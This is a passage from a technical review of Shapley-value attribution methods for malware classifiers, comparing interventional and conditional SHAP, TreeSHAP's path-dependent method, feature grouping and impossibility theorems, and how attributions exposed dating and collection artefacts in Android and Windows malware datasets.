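| B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B and R | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the interventional rule, B adds 0.50 whether it joins before or after R, and R never adds anything, so the attributions are 0.50 for B and 0 for R. Under the conditional rule, R adds 0.40 if it joins first, because a file with a UPX0 section probably has high entropy, and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is 0.20. B adds 0.50 if it joins first and 0.10 if it joins second, so its attribution is 0.30.

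In another dataset, half of all files still have B = 1, but only 20% of those with R = 1 do. The interventional attributions stay the same. Under the conditional rule, R receives (0.20 − 0.50)/2 = −0.15 and B receives 0.65. The section name now appears to count against the file being malicious, although neither the classifier nor the file has changed.

### Arguments for each rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional rule on causal grounds. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers a program receives as inputs. Whatever causes the properties to occur together, only the inputs determine the program's output. To measure the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them to the chosen values and let the others vary as they normally would. The expected output is then E[Y | do(X_C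 = x_C)] in Judea Pearl's causal notation, where Y is the program's output, and it equals the interventional value. The conditional rule instead treats the chosen values as observed, which changes what one should expect of the other inputs. As a result, it gives R credit for the effect of B.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the rules on linear models. They drew four features at random from a dataset of smartphone motion recordings with 561 features, fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. They took w_i (x_i − E[x_i]) as each feature's true contribution, and interventional values came closer to it. But that expression is the interventional Shapley value for a linear model, so the test was circular.

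Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional rule because it violates what they call the Dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for any feature the model does not use. Shapley's null-player axiom does not guarantee this, because a feature like R is not a null player in the conditional game if knowing its value changes the expected output. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi's linear model used three of ten measurements, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

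They found a further problem when they computed conditional values directly from the training data. If each of a file's feature values is unique in the dataset, knowing any one of them identifies the file. The first feature added then receives all the credit, and since each feature comes first equally often, they all get the same attribution, whatever the classifier does. Exact file sizes and byte frequencies could easily cause this in PE data. Averaging over similar files instead of identical ones avoids the problem, but in their tests the attributions changed with the definition of "similar".

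The main argument for the conditional rule is that a classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be irrelevant. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that assuming features are independent can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, attributes part of the problem to feature combinations that never occurred in training. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) reports a second argument, that only the conditional rule is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. If a coalition represents partial knowledge of a file, someone who knows that the file has a UPX0 section should not still expect average entropy.

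In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In their first example, a bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and applicants want to know what to change. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because resetting a feature in a logistic model lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional attribution, but it shows what the attribution measures.

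In the second example, researchers want to find the genes that influence a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one of several correlated features and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had omitted. Interventional SHAP also did better with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, in place of the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while a necessary step in the conditional calculation took six hours.

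Like the loan applicants, a malware analyst who wants to know whether a classifier uses an artefact is better served by the interventional rule, although a small attribution does not by itself rule out reliance on the artefact. Conditional values can help show whether scores vary with a feature the model never receives. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model of five-year mortality, and conditional SHAP still credited it because it was correlated with the features in the model. An analyst could similarly include a file's collection date among the players to see whether a classifier's scores vary with it. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that act as surrogates for an excluded one.

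### What the software computes

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional rule as standard, but the SHAP library, the most widely used software for trees, does not follow it. According to its documentation, the tree explainer uses the interventional rule if the analyst supplies background data. Otherwise it uses TreeSHAP's original weighting by training counts, known as the path-dependent method. The background data is an optional argument, so leaving it out changes the value function.

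TreeSHAP's path-dependent method was meant to approximate conditional values. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that in general it matches neither conditional nor marginal values, however large the training set. It can also rank features differently in two trees that compute the same function.

In an invented example, a classifier outputs 1 only for files that are both packed and unsigned. Half of the training files are packed, half are unsigned, and 45% are both. If the tree tests for packing first, its second test applies only to packed files, 90% of which are unsigned. For a packed, unsigned file, the path-dependent method gives 0.475 to packing and 0.075 to the missing signature. If the tree tests for the signature first, the two values are swapped. Interventional SHAP gives each feature 0.275 in both trees, because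 it depends only on the classifier's outputs.

Exact conditional Shapley values require the distribution of the missing features given every possible set of known ones. Analysts rarely know these distributions, so they estimate them. Aas and colleagues used normal distributions or gave more weight to training examples close to the one being explained, and other researchers have trained neural networks. Each method introduces its own errors, and in a dataset with thousands of dependent features, few files are similar enough to learn from.

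### Four lemmas for Windows malware

Mohseni and colleagues restated the problems of dependence as four lemmas about static PE features.

Lemma 1 concerns the hybrids used in interventional SHAP, which take one block of features from one file and the rest from another. If the two blocks are dependent, hybrids cannot have the same distribution as real files. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how far the joint distribution of two blocks is from what it would be if they were independent. It is zero only when they are independent.

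The lemma does not prove Mohseni and colleagues' conclusion that interventional SHAP tests the classifier on combinations no real executable would exhibit, because a combination may be possible but rarer in real files than among the hybrids. In the example above, 10% of files with a UPX0 section lack high entropy, so interventional SHAP overrepresents a combination that does occur. Other hybrids are impossible, such as a long list of imported functions with a header that records no import table. A decision tree still returns a score for these, even though it was trained on no such files.

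Lemma 2 concerns conditional SHAP when m features carry exactly the same information and the classifier uses only one of them. The first of these features to join the coalition supplies all the information they share, so the others add nothing. Each is equally likely to be first, so each receives 1/m of the credit. If the used feature would have received 0.50 by itself, adding four copies reduces its attribution to 0.10 and gives each copy 0.10 as well.

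Lemma 3 extends this to imperfect proxies. If the classifier's output is g(B), and R has the value r in the file, R receives

φ_R = ½ (E[g(B) | R = r] − E[g(B)])

This is the calculation that gave R an attribution of 0.20. An unused feature receives credit whenever its value changes the expected output.

Lemma 4 follows from the same formula. The attribution is positive if the expected output among files with R = r is higher than average, and negative if it is lower. It can be higher in one dataset and lower in another, which is how the attribution of R became −0.15. Lemmas 3 and 4 extend to malware features the objections raised earlier by Janzing and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi. Lemmas 2 to 4 apply only to conditional values, not to the interventional values that the SHAP library computes from background data.

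### How dependent are PE features?

Mohseni and colleagues tested whether real PE features are dependent in EMBER-2018, EMBER2024 and BODMAS, a dataset designed for studying how Windows malware changes over time. They trained LightGBM and XGBoost detectors on each dataset, with AUCs from 0.953 to 0.996.

Averaging the absolute correlations between the features of each pair of groups in EMBER-2018 and BODMAS reveals a cluster of byte histograms, strings and byte entropy in both datasets, with weaker links to sections and headers. The cluster is stronger in BODMAS. The suggested common causes are packing, file size, compilers and characteristics of malware families. These correlations satisfy the condition of Lemma 1 but do not show how many hybrids are impossible or how much the hybrids distort the attributions.

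For EMBER2024, Mohseni and colleagues used a different measure, interaction information, which is positive when two feature groups together reveal more about the prediction than the sum of what each reveals alone. The largest values, about 0.20 bits, were among data directories, headers, digital signatures and imports. They treat this as evidence for Lemma 1, but two features can interact in this way without being dependent. Suppose two fair coins determine a label that is 1 when exactly one of them lands heads. Neither coin alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. The coins are still independent, so swapping their values between examples creates no unusual combination. The EMBER2024 results therefore show that the groups interact, but not that interventional SHAP creates unrealistic files.

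### The duplication experiment

Lemma 2 implies that a feature loses 50% of its attribution when an identical feature is added. Mohseni and colleagues tested this on EMBER-2018 by adding exact copies of existing features. In a test with LightGBM and 20 copied features, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.061, a loss of 49.5%. The copies received 2.262.

Increasing the number of copies from 0 to 100 did not change accuracy, but it did change the attributions. For LightGBM, the loss of attribution settled between 40% and 50%, with a mean of 44.6% and a median of 44.3%. For XGBoost, it varied erratically, with a mean of 37.9% and a median of only 28.9%. Some feature groups lost more than 80% of their original attribution, while others occasionally gained attribution.

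The paper states that the detectors were held fixed, so that only the explanation could have changed. But its account of the results suggests that Mohseni and colleagues retrained them. They attribute LightGBM's plateau to further copies that "enter few or no splits", and XGBoost's swings to how it breaks ties among exact duplicates. Tree learners choose splits only during training, so a copy could enter a split only if it was in the training table. They also checked whether accuracy remained stable, which would have been unnecessary if the classifiers were unchanged.

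The attributions also suggest that the trees were trained after the copies were added. Filom and colleagues show that the interventional and path-dependent methods give no credit to a feature absent from a tree, so both would have given the copies exactly 0 if the trees had predated them. Conditional SHAP could credit copies that a fixed classifier ignores, but Shapley's symmetry axiom would require each copy to receive exactly as much as its original. The copies received about 10% more in total. Estimation error might explain that gap, but Mohseni and colleagues specify neither the SHAP variant nor the background data.

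If they did retrain the detectors, the new trees used the copies, and SHAP's attributions to them were correct. Changing a copy while keeping its original fixed would then change some outputs, so the experiment would not confirm Lemma 2, which concerns copies that the classifier ignores. The loss of about half has a simpler explanation: two identical columns offer equally good splits, and a learner may choose either. In a GitHub discussion of a similar effect in scikit-learn, *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?*, one participant suggests that the choice between equally good splits is arbitrary. If a learner always chose the first column, the copies would receive no attribution. The size of the loss would then depend on how the software breaks ties and whether it samples columns at random, which could also explain why LightGBM and XGBoost differed.

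Retraining would also explain the plateau. With 100 copies of the same feature, Lemma 2 implies that the original should lose 99% of its credit, not the observed 40–50%. Mohseni and colleagues attribute the difference to LightGBM effectively using only about two of the identical columns, but that is also a result of how the trees were built. A direct test of the lemma would keep the old trees, add columns they don't use, and calculate interventional and conditional values separately.

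The result still matters for finding artefacts because it shows that equally accurate classifiers can divide credit differently among features that carry the same information. Suppose a file's linker version, Rich header and imports all reveal its age, and each receives an attribution of 0.20. A behavioural feature with 0.30 will rank above all three, although together they contribute twice as much.

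### Choosing the background data

Interventional attributions explain the difference between a file's score and the average score of the background files, so the choice of background determines what the file is compared with. In the invented collection described earlier, a linear classifier gave the app-store address a weight of −1. The attribution for that address depends on the background as follows.

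| Background | Average value of the address | App without the address | App with the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0.905 | +0.905 | −0.095 |
| Benign apps only | 0.99 | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| Malicious apps only | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

An analyst who explains a malicious app against a background of other malicious apps will hardly notice the artefact, because most of those apps also lack the address. Against a background of benign apps, the same feature receives almost the largest attribution its weight allows.

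Sundararajan and Najmi recommend choosing the comparison to suit the question. A rejected loan applicant cannot change their age, so a baseline of the same age gives that feature an attribution of zero and leaves only features the applicant can change. Similarly, a background that matches a malware sample's market and year removes most of the credit for traces of either. This can help an analyst compare the remaining features, but it would hide an artefact of origin or date. An analyst looking for such an artefact needs a background that includes files from the sources and periods the classifier may be telling apart.

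The size of the background also affects the attributions. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random files, and the running time grows in proportion to their number. Filom and colleagues show that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of files, so using ten times as many cuts the typical error to about a third. In the invented collection, a random background of 100 apps would contain about nine malicious ones. The estimated average for the store address would typically be off by 0.03, compared with 0.01 for 1,000 apps. Errors this small would not hide the address, but they could change the order of features with similar attributions.

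If the analyst supplies no background data, the comparison reflects the training set's mixture of classes, markets and dates, including any artefacts in it.

### Grouping dependent features

Dependence is commonly handled by treating related features as one player. In the example of B and R, the pair receives 0.50 under both rules, because the only coalitions left are the empty one and the full one. Copies of a feature cannot dilute the total if they are all in the same group. If the groups are independent of one another, interventional and conditional SHAP give each group the same attribution, even if the features within a group are dependent. Grouping also makes exact calculation feasible. For example, the eight feature groups of the original EMBER dataset form only 256 coalitions.

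Aas and colleagues proposed adding up the Shapley values of dependent features. *groupShapley* (2021) instead treats each group as a single player when computing Shapley values, which can give a different result. In the earlier case, a classifier's output rises by 0.60 only if three features are all known. Each feature receives 0.20, so any two add up to 0.40. If those two are grouped as one player, the group and the third feature each receive 0.30, because the output rises only when both are known. An analyst who reports a group's attribution should therefore say which method produced it.

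The existing EMBER groups do not entirely solve the problem. Mohseni and colleagues found correlations between histograms, strings and byte entropy. Merging the three would remove that dependence between groups, but the analyst could no longer separate the contribution of byte content from that of readable text. A collection artefact can also leave traces in many groups, as a file's age does in headers and imports. An analyst who already suspects an artefact can group the features that carry its traces and measure their joint contribution, but features that indicate both age and behaviour may belong in more than one group.

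The Owen value, a two-level version of the Shapley value, first divides credit among groups and then among the features within each group. This gives more detail than a group total, but it can again credit an unused feature. If B and R form the only group, the Owen value equals their ordinary Shapley value, and the conditional rule again gives 0.20 to the unused section name. Reporting only the group total avoids this but doesn't show which features in the group are responsible. A large attribution for EMBER's header group, for example, could be due to the timestamp, the linker version or the type of machine the program targets.

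## What does a large or small attribution prove about the classifier?

A classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output for some inputs. For exact interventional SHAP, a large attribution proves reliance, subject to some qualifications, but an attribution near zero does not prove that the classifier ignores the feature. Analysts often draw both inferences.

### From a large attribution to reliance

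Suppose a classifier ignores the linker version. Under the interventional rule, each of that feature's marginal contributions compares pairs of hybrids that differ only in their linker version. The classifier gives both hybrids in a pair the same output, so the attribution is exactly zero. So if an exact attribution is not zero, however small it is, the classifier gives different outputs to at least one pair and therefore relies on the feature.

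A nonzero attribution does not always prove that the classifier uses a feature. Sampling error in KernelSHAP can give a small nonzero value to a feature the classifier ignores. Conditional SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero value even when the calculation is exact.

A classifier's reliance on a feature may also affect its output only on hybrids that resemble no real file. Suppose half of all files have both a UPX0 and a UPX1 section and the other half have neither. One classifier flags files with UPX0, another flags files with UPX1, and a third flags only files with both. All three give the same output for every real file. For a packed file, however, the attributions of UPX0 and UPX1 are 0.50 and 0 in the first classifier, 0 and 0.50 in the second, and 0.25 each in the third. The attributions correctly describe three different programs, but the programs' outputs would differ only if someone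 altered a file or a new kind of file appeared.

### From a small attribution to no reliance

A small attribution is weaker evidence because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a training set merges two collections, and malware is newer than the benign files in the first but older in the second. The classifier may treat a recent linker version (a) differently depending on whether the file has a trace of the second collection (b). An analyst explains a file that has both features using a single reference file that has neither, so each coalition's value is the classifier's output for one input.

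| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| a | 0.4 |
| b | 0.8 |
| a and b | 0.4 |

Feature a adds 0.4 if it joins first and −0.4 if it joins after b, so its attribution is (0.4 − 0.4)/2 = 0. Feature b adds 0.8 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is 0.4. Giving the same file the older linker version would raise its score from 0.4 to 0.8, yet an analyst who sees the zero attribution might conclude that the classifier ignores the file's age.

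Explaining more files often reveals such a feature. With the same reference file, the linker version has an attribution of 0.4 in a recent file without the trace. But if every recent file in the sample also has the trace, the linker version's attribution is zero in all of them, and so is its mean absolute attribution.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the same failure can occur when the background is the whole dataset. In the paper's example, all data points lie on a ring in the plane defined by two features. The function's output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's attribution is zero everywhere on the ring. This happens because SHAP also evaluates the function at hybrid points off the ring, and the outputs there offset the variation on it.

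Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's interventional attribution is zero for every combination of values that the individual features can take, including combinations absent from the data, then the function does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations. An analyst can approximate this test by shuffling each column of the feature table independently and computing the attributions on the shuffled table.

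When an attribution is small but not zero, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the classifier has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and one feature's mean absolute attribution is at most ε when both the explained files and the background come from the shuffled distribution. Some function that ignores the feature then matches the classifier with a mean squared error below d²ε. To guarantee an error below 0.01, ε must be at most 0.000025 with 20 features and 0.0000000025 with 2,000. This error is an average over shuffled files, so it could be much larger on real files if they are rare among the shuffled ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say that better methods exist for eliminating features.

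### What interaction values add

Interaction values can expose cancellation between two features. For features i and j, the Shapley interaction is

I_ij = Σ [|C|! (M − |C| − 2)! / (M − 1)!] × [v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C)], summed over every coalition C that contains neither i nor j

The second bracket measures how much the effect of one feature changes when the other is known. In the linker example, it is 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8. The SHAP interaction values that Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced split this equally, −0.4 to each feature, and treat the rest of each attribution as a separate effect. The linker version has a separate effect of 0.4 and a joint effect of −0.4, which cancel to give its ordinary attribution of 0.

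Pairwise values can still hide interactions among three features. Suppose a feature raises the score by 0.2 when neither of two others is known, lowers it by 0.4 when exactly one of them is known, and raises it by 0.2 when both are. Its Shapley value is 0, and so is its interaction with each of the others, because the changes in its effect, −0.6 and +0.6, average to 0. The number of pairs is also an obstacle, since it grows from 190 for 20 features to almost two million for 2,000.

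### An impossibility theorem

Even without interactions between features, an attribution can be a poor guide to how the score would change if a feature changed slightly. Suppose a classifier uses only the entropy of a file's bytes, and it gives the file being explained a score of 0.6 and the background files an average score of 0.4. The attribution to entropy is the difference, 0.2, whether slightly higher entropy would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, as long as the background average stays at 0.4.

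Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. An analyst has two hypotheses about how the output behaves as a feature varies within a certain distance of its value in the file. For example, the output might be constant or it might rise. The analyst must choose between them from the attributions alone. The theorem has four assumptions:

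- The attribution method is complete, which is another name for local accuracy.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the classifier is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the file, and some background files have values beyond the range being tested.
- The possible classifiers include functions that behave as either hypothesis states within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this condition.

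Interventional SHAP is complete and linear. So is integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. For any rule the analyst might use to interpret such attributions, the theorem gives

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true. Each is calculated for the classifier that makes it lowest. Choosing between the hypotheses by coin toss gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

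The proof constructs two classifiers, each of which follows one of the hypotheses near the file's value. Further away, a sloping line adjusts the average output over the background data so that the feature has the same attribution in both classifiers. A positive attribution therefore does not show that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution does not show that small changes would have no effect.

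An analyst can still infer from a nonzero exact attribution that the classifier relies on the feature. If a one-feature classifier is flat near the file but the attribution is not zero, its output must vary somewhere else. The theorem does not apply to two-valued features, such as Drebin's, because they cannot vary continuously. Boosted trees do not satisfy the fourth assumption, since their outputs change in steps, but a similar construction works with a step in place of the sloping line. An analyst who knows that the classifier is linear can infer its local behaviour from the attributions.

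The theorem concerns worst-case classifiers, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied individual features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all tests, SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing when used to predict which direction of change would raise the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. The experiments included no malware data and no tree-based models. They also measured sensitivity to fairly small changes, and a classifier can rely heavily on a feature without being sensitive to small changes in it.

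As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on altered inputs. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough random queries will detect local sensitivity with a probability as close to 1 as desired. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 queries have more than a 90% chance of detecting an output change above 1%, with no false alarms. Tree models do not need this assumption because their output can change only at the thresholds they test. An analyst can therefore try one value in each interval between a feature's thresholds and learn exactly how a file's score depends on that feature.

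In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much a single explanation narrows down the possible classifiers. They call an explanation informative if the set of classifiers consistent with it is less able to fit random labels than the set consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, interventional SHAP is not informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. The attributions depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained file. A deep enough tree can treat those inputs separately and behave in almost any way on the rest.

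If the tree's depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative, although the theorem does not quantify how informative. The negative result assumes continuous features, for which two files almost never share an exact value. Files described by zeros and ones nearly always share some values, so the proof does not apply to Drebin's features. The standard is also strict, since SHAP fails it for sums of deep one-feature trees even though it gives every feature's exact contribution to the explained prediction. The failure means one file's attributions need not reveal how the classifier treats other files.

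### Irrelevant features with large attributions

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) object to Shapley values on logical grounds. They look for sets of features sufficient for a prediction, meaning that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values, whatever the others are. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

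One of their examples, restated in terms of apps, is a classifier that flags an app only if it contains a certain web address and requests exactly two of three permissions. An app that contains the address and requests all three permissions is not flagged. The three permissions are sufficient for this prediction, since the app would not be flagged with or without the address. No minimal sufficient set includes the address, so it is irrelevant to the prediction. Yet if all 16 combinations of features are equally common, the address has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, at 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each permission.

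The classifier does rely on the address, since adding or removing it changes the output for an app that requests only two of the permissions. The example is therefore consistent with the rule that interventional SHAP gives zero to unused features. But it shows that a feature can receive a large attribution for an app whose verdict does not depend on it.

Another of their examples matters more for artefacts. Suppose a classifier uses a trace of the app's market to choose between two rules. It flags apps without the trace if they request permission P, and apps with the trace if they request permission Q. For an app with all three features, the Shapley values are 0.125 for P, 0.375 for Q and 0 for the market trace. Yet the trace is relevant, because the trace and Q together guarantee that the classifier flags the app. A classifier that had learned a separate rule for each market could therefore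 depend on the market in every prediction, even though the trace has a Shapley value of 0 for an app like this one.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) examines how common such cases are across all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, giving 1,048,544 predictions in total.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all predictions |
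|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions also exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. Neither result shows how often trained malware classifiers behave this way. Most of the functions in the count are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, and the calculation treats every input as equally common.

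*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things by arguing that a feature can be of the greatest importance for a prediction and still have a Shapley value of zero. It adds that Štrumbelj and Kononenko justified Shapley values by claiming that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives zero. That claim is true of a feature that never changes the output for any input, but not of one that is irrelevant only to a single prediction. Much of the dispute arises from this ambiguity in "no influence". The market trace's value of zero is a problem under either meaning, because the classifier relies on the trace.

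Later work keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposed several alternatives, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopted one modelled on measures of voting power, in which a feature receives credit when adding it makes an insufficient set sufficient. If sufficient sets have a value of 1 and all others 0, each permission in the first app example receives 1/3 and the address receives 0. In the market example, P and the market trace receive 1/6 each and Q receives 2/3. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) formally requires a feature's score to be zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant.

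These corrected scores are better suited to explaining one verdict than to auditing the classifier as a whole, because a zero for one file does not rule out reliance on that feature in other files, as the web address shows. With values of only 0 and 1, they also cannot distinguish a feature that moves a score just over the threshold from one that moves it far over. Deciding whether a set is sufficient means accounting for every possible value of the remaining features, including combinations that no real file could have. For complex models, this can require automated reasoning software.

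### Agreement and stability

An analyst might compare several explanation methods in case one misleads, but the methods often disagree. In 2020, Warnecke, Arp, Wressnegger and Rieck evaluated explanation methods for deep learning in security. According to Mohseni and colleagues' summary, they found that the methods struggled with structured security data and gave unstable results. Fan and colleagues assessed five methods on Android malware in the same year, starting from the observation that such methods generally did not agree. Günther and colleagues write that in machine learning more broadly, explanations are sensitive to parameter settings and often differ widely between methods.

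Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct. If the entropy classifier's output is flat around the explained file, the gradient is 0 because a small change in entropy would not affect the score, while the SHAP value is 0.2 because the file scores 0.2 above the background average. Agreement may not be informative either. When a classifier is a sum of one-feature functions, completeness and linearity guarantee that SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions for the same background, so one cannot be used to check the other.

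Stability can also mean several things. Repeating KernelSHAP on the same classifier and file shows only the sampling error. Retraining the classifier can change the attributions for legitimate reasons, such as the new version using UPX1 where the old one used UPX0. Stability across similar inputs can be more useful. Günther and colleagues prove that, for functions with bounded gradients, a gradient explanation is informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes only slowly around the explained point, and uninformative otherwise. However, a developer can still deliberately build a model whose attributions are consistent but mislead an auditor.

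## Which artefacts have attributions exposed in malware classifiers?

Attributions have helped researchers discover that classifiers were recognising the age of Android apps, gaps in event logs, and traces of the tools and certificates used to produce Windows programs. Many of these findings come from explanation methods other than SHAP. In every case, researchers also had to know what a feature meant or how the files had been collected to recognise it as an artefact.

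### The age of Android apps

The most detailed evidence concerns temporal inconsistency in Android datasets and does not involve Shapley values. In *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) collected 165,000 AndroZoo apps dated 2010 to 2020 and reproduced three published approaches. The first was Drebin, whose feature weights serve as its explanation. The second was XMal, a neural network whose explanation is the attention weight it computes for each of 154 permissions and API calls. The third, from a study by Fan and colleagues, used LIME to explain several classifiers, which Liu and colleagues trained on the same 154 features. They left out SHAP because Fan and colleagues' results had favoured LIME.

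The apps' dates were worth checking because malware archives are seldom updated, while new benign apps are easy to download from Google Play. Liu and colleagues found six published detectors whose malware was mostly older than their benign apps, and all six had reported accuracies or F1 scores of at least 0.96.

They tested the three approaches by tenfold cross-validation on five datasets, each with equal numbers of malicious and benign apps. They also used Google's developer documentation to identify features that Android had added or removed. They counted deprecated features, which still work but which Google advises against, as removed. For each test app, they checked whether any of its ten most important features had been added or removed. The percentages for Drebin were as follows, with malicious apps first and benign apps second.

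| Malware | Benign apps | Accuracy | Added feature in top ten | Removed feature in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 0.924 | 33% / 49% | 83% / 37% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 0.926 | 14% / 11% | 90% / 37% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 0.954 | 48% / 67% | 35% / 16% |
| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 0.991 | 93% / 10% | 30% / 43% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 0.993 | 18% / 90% | 84% / 25% |

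Accuracy was highest when the benign apps and the malware had different dates, and added features then appeared mainly in the explanations of the newer class. When the benign apps were newer, 90% of them had an added feature in their top ten, compared with 18% of the malware. The pattern reversed when the malware was newer.

Removed features are weaker evidence that a classifier learned dates, because 90% of the malware had one in its top ten even when both classes dated from 2018 to 2020. The other approaches had accuracies of 0.98 to 0.99 with old malware and new benign apps, and removed features were about equally common in their explanations of both classes, at 77% to 82%. Added features still separated the classes, appearing in the top ten for 77% to 83% of benign apps but at most about 2% of malicious ones.

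The documentation also accounted for only some of the features that reflected an app's age. When Liu and colleagues trained Drebin on malware from 2010 and benign apps from 2020, only three of the ten leading features for benign apps were documented additions. The other seven also mattered only when the benign apps were recent. Comparing classifiers trained on different years revealed these features, but checking a single explanation against the documentation would have missed them. Using fewer features did not solve the problem, since the classifiers with only 154 features also improved as the gap in dates grew.

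The strongest evidence that Drebin had learned to classify apps by date came from switching which class was older between training and testing. Liu and colleagues trained it on old malware and new benign apps, then tested it on new malware and old benign apps. Its accuracy was 0.14, where guessing would have given 0.5. When they trained it on new malware and old benign apps and tested it on the reverse, its accuracy was 0.10.

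Unfamiliar malware alone cannot explain these results. In the first test, Drebin detected only 5% of the malware, and its accuracy implies that it also flagged about 77% of the benign apps. Failing to recognise new malware would not make a classifier flag most of the old benign apps. The swap does not identify the features responsible, but the attributions provide plausible candidates.

### Why getDeviceId changed sides

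One of those candidates is the API method getDeviceId, which returns a phone's unique identifier. Both malware and ordinary apps called it, and Google deprecated it in Android 8.0, released in 2017. It looks like a sign of malice because spyware can use the identifier to track the phone's owner, and earlier studies of Drebin and XMal had listed the method among the main features of malware.

Liu and colleagues reported the average importance of several such features in Drebin's predictions. In each pair below, the first figure is for malicious apps and the second is for benign ones. A positive figure means the feature supported the app's correct class.

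| Feature | Change in Android | New malware, old benign apps | Old malware, new benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advertising screen | Added in 2013 | 0.59 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.92 |
| Permission to read external storage | Added in 2012 | 1.13 / −0.03 | −0.18 / 0.54 |
| getDeviceId | Deprecated in 2017 | −0.03 / 0.05 | 0.44 / −0.16 |
| HttpPost, used to send data to a server | Deprecated in 2015 | −0.03 / 0.10 | 0.38 / −0.36 |

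When the malware was old and the benign apps were new, getDeviceId counted towards "malicious". A feature's average importance here is its weight multiplied by the share of apps that contain it, so getDeviceId's averages of 0.44 for the old malware and 0.16 for the new benign apps suggest that it was almost three times as common in the malware. When the dates were reversed, it was more common in the benign apps and its weight changed sign, so it counted slightly towards "benign".

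The getDeviceId call was strong evidence of malice in one dataset but only weak evidence of harmlessness in the other, possibly because it indicates both age and malice. With old malware, the two would push its weight in the same direction, while with new malware they would partly cancel. The high share of removed features in the explanations of recent malware, even when the dates matched, is consistent with this. An analyst who sees getDeviceId at the top of a list cannot tell from its rank how much of its importance comes from age and how much from malice.

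### Missing logs and different machines

The clearest case of SHAP leading to the discovery of a data-collection fault involves records of running programs. In *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues ran Windows programs and recorded their activity with Event Tracing for Windows, the operating system's built-in logging system. They counted how often each type of event occurred, such as reading a file or opening a registry key, trained a random forest on the counts, and explained its predictions with TreeSHAP.

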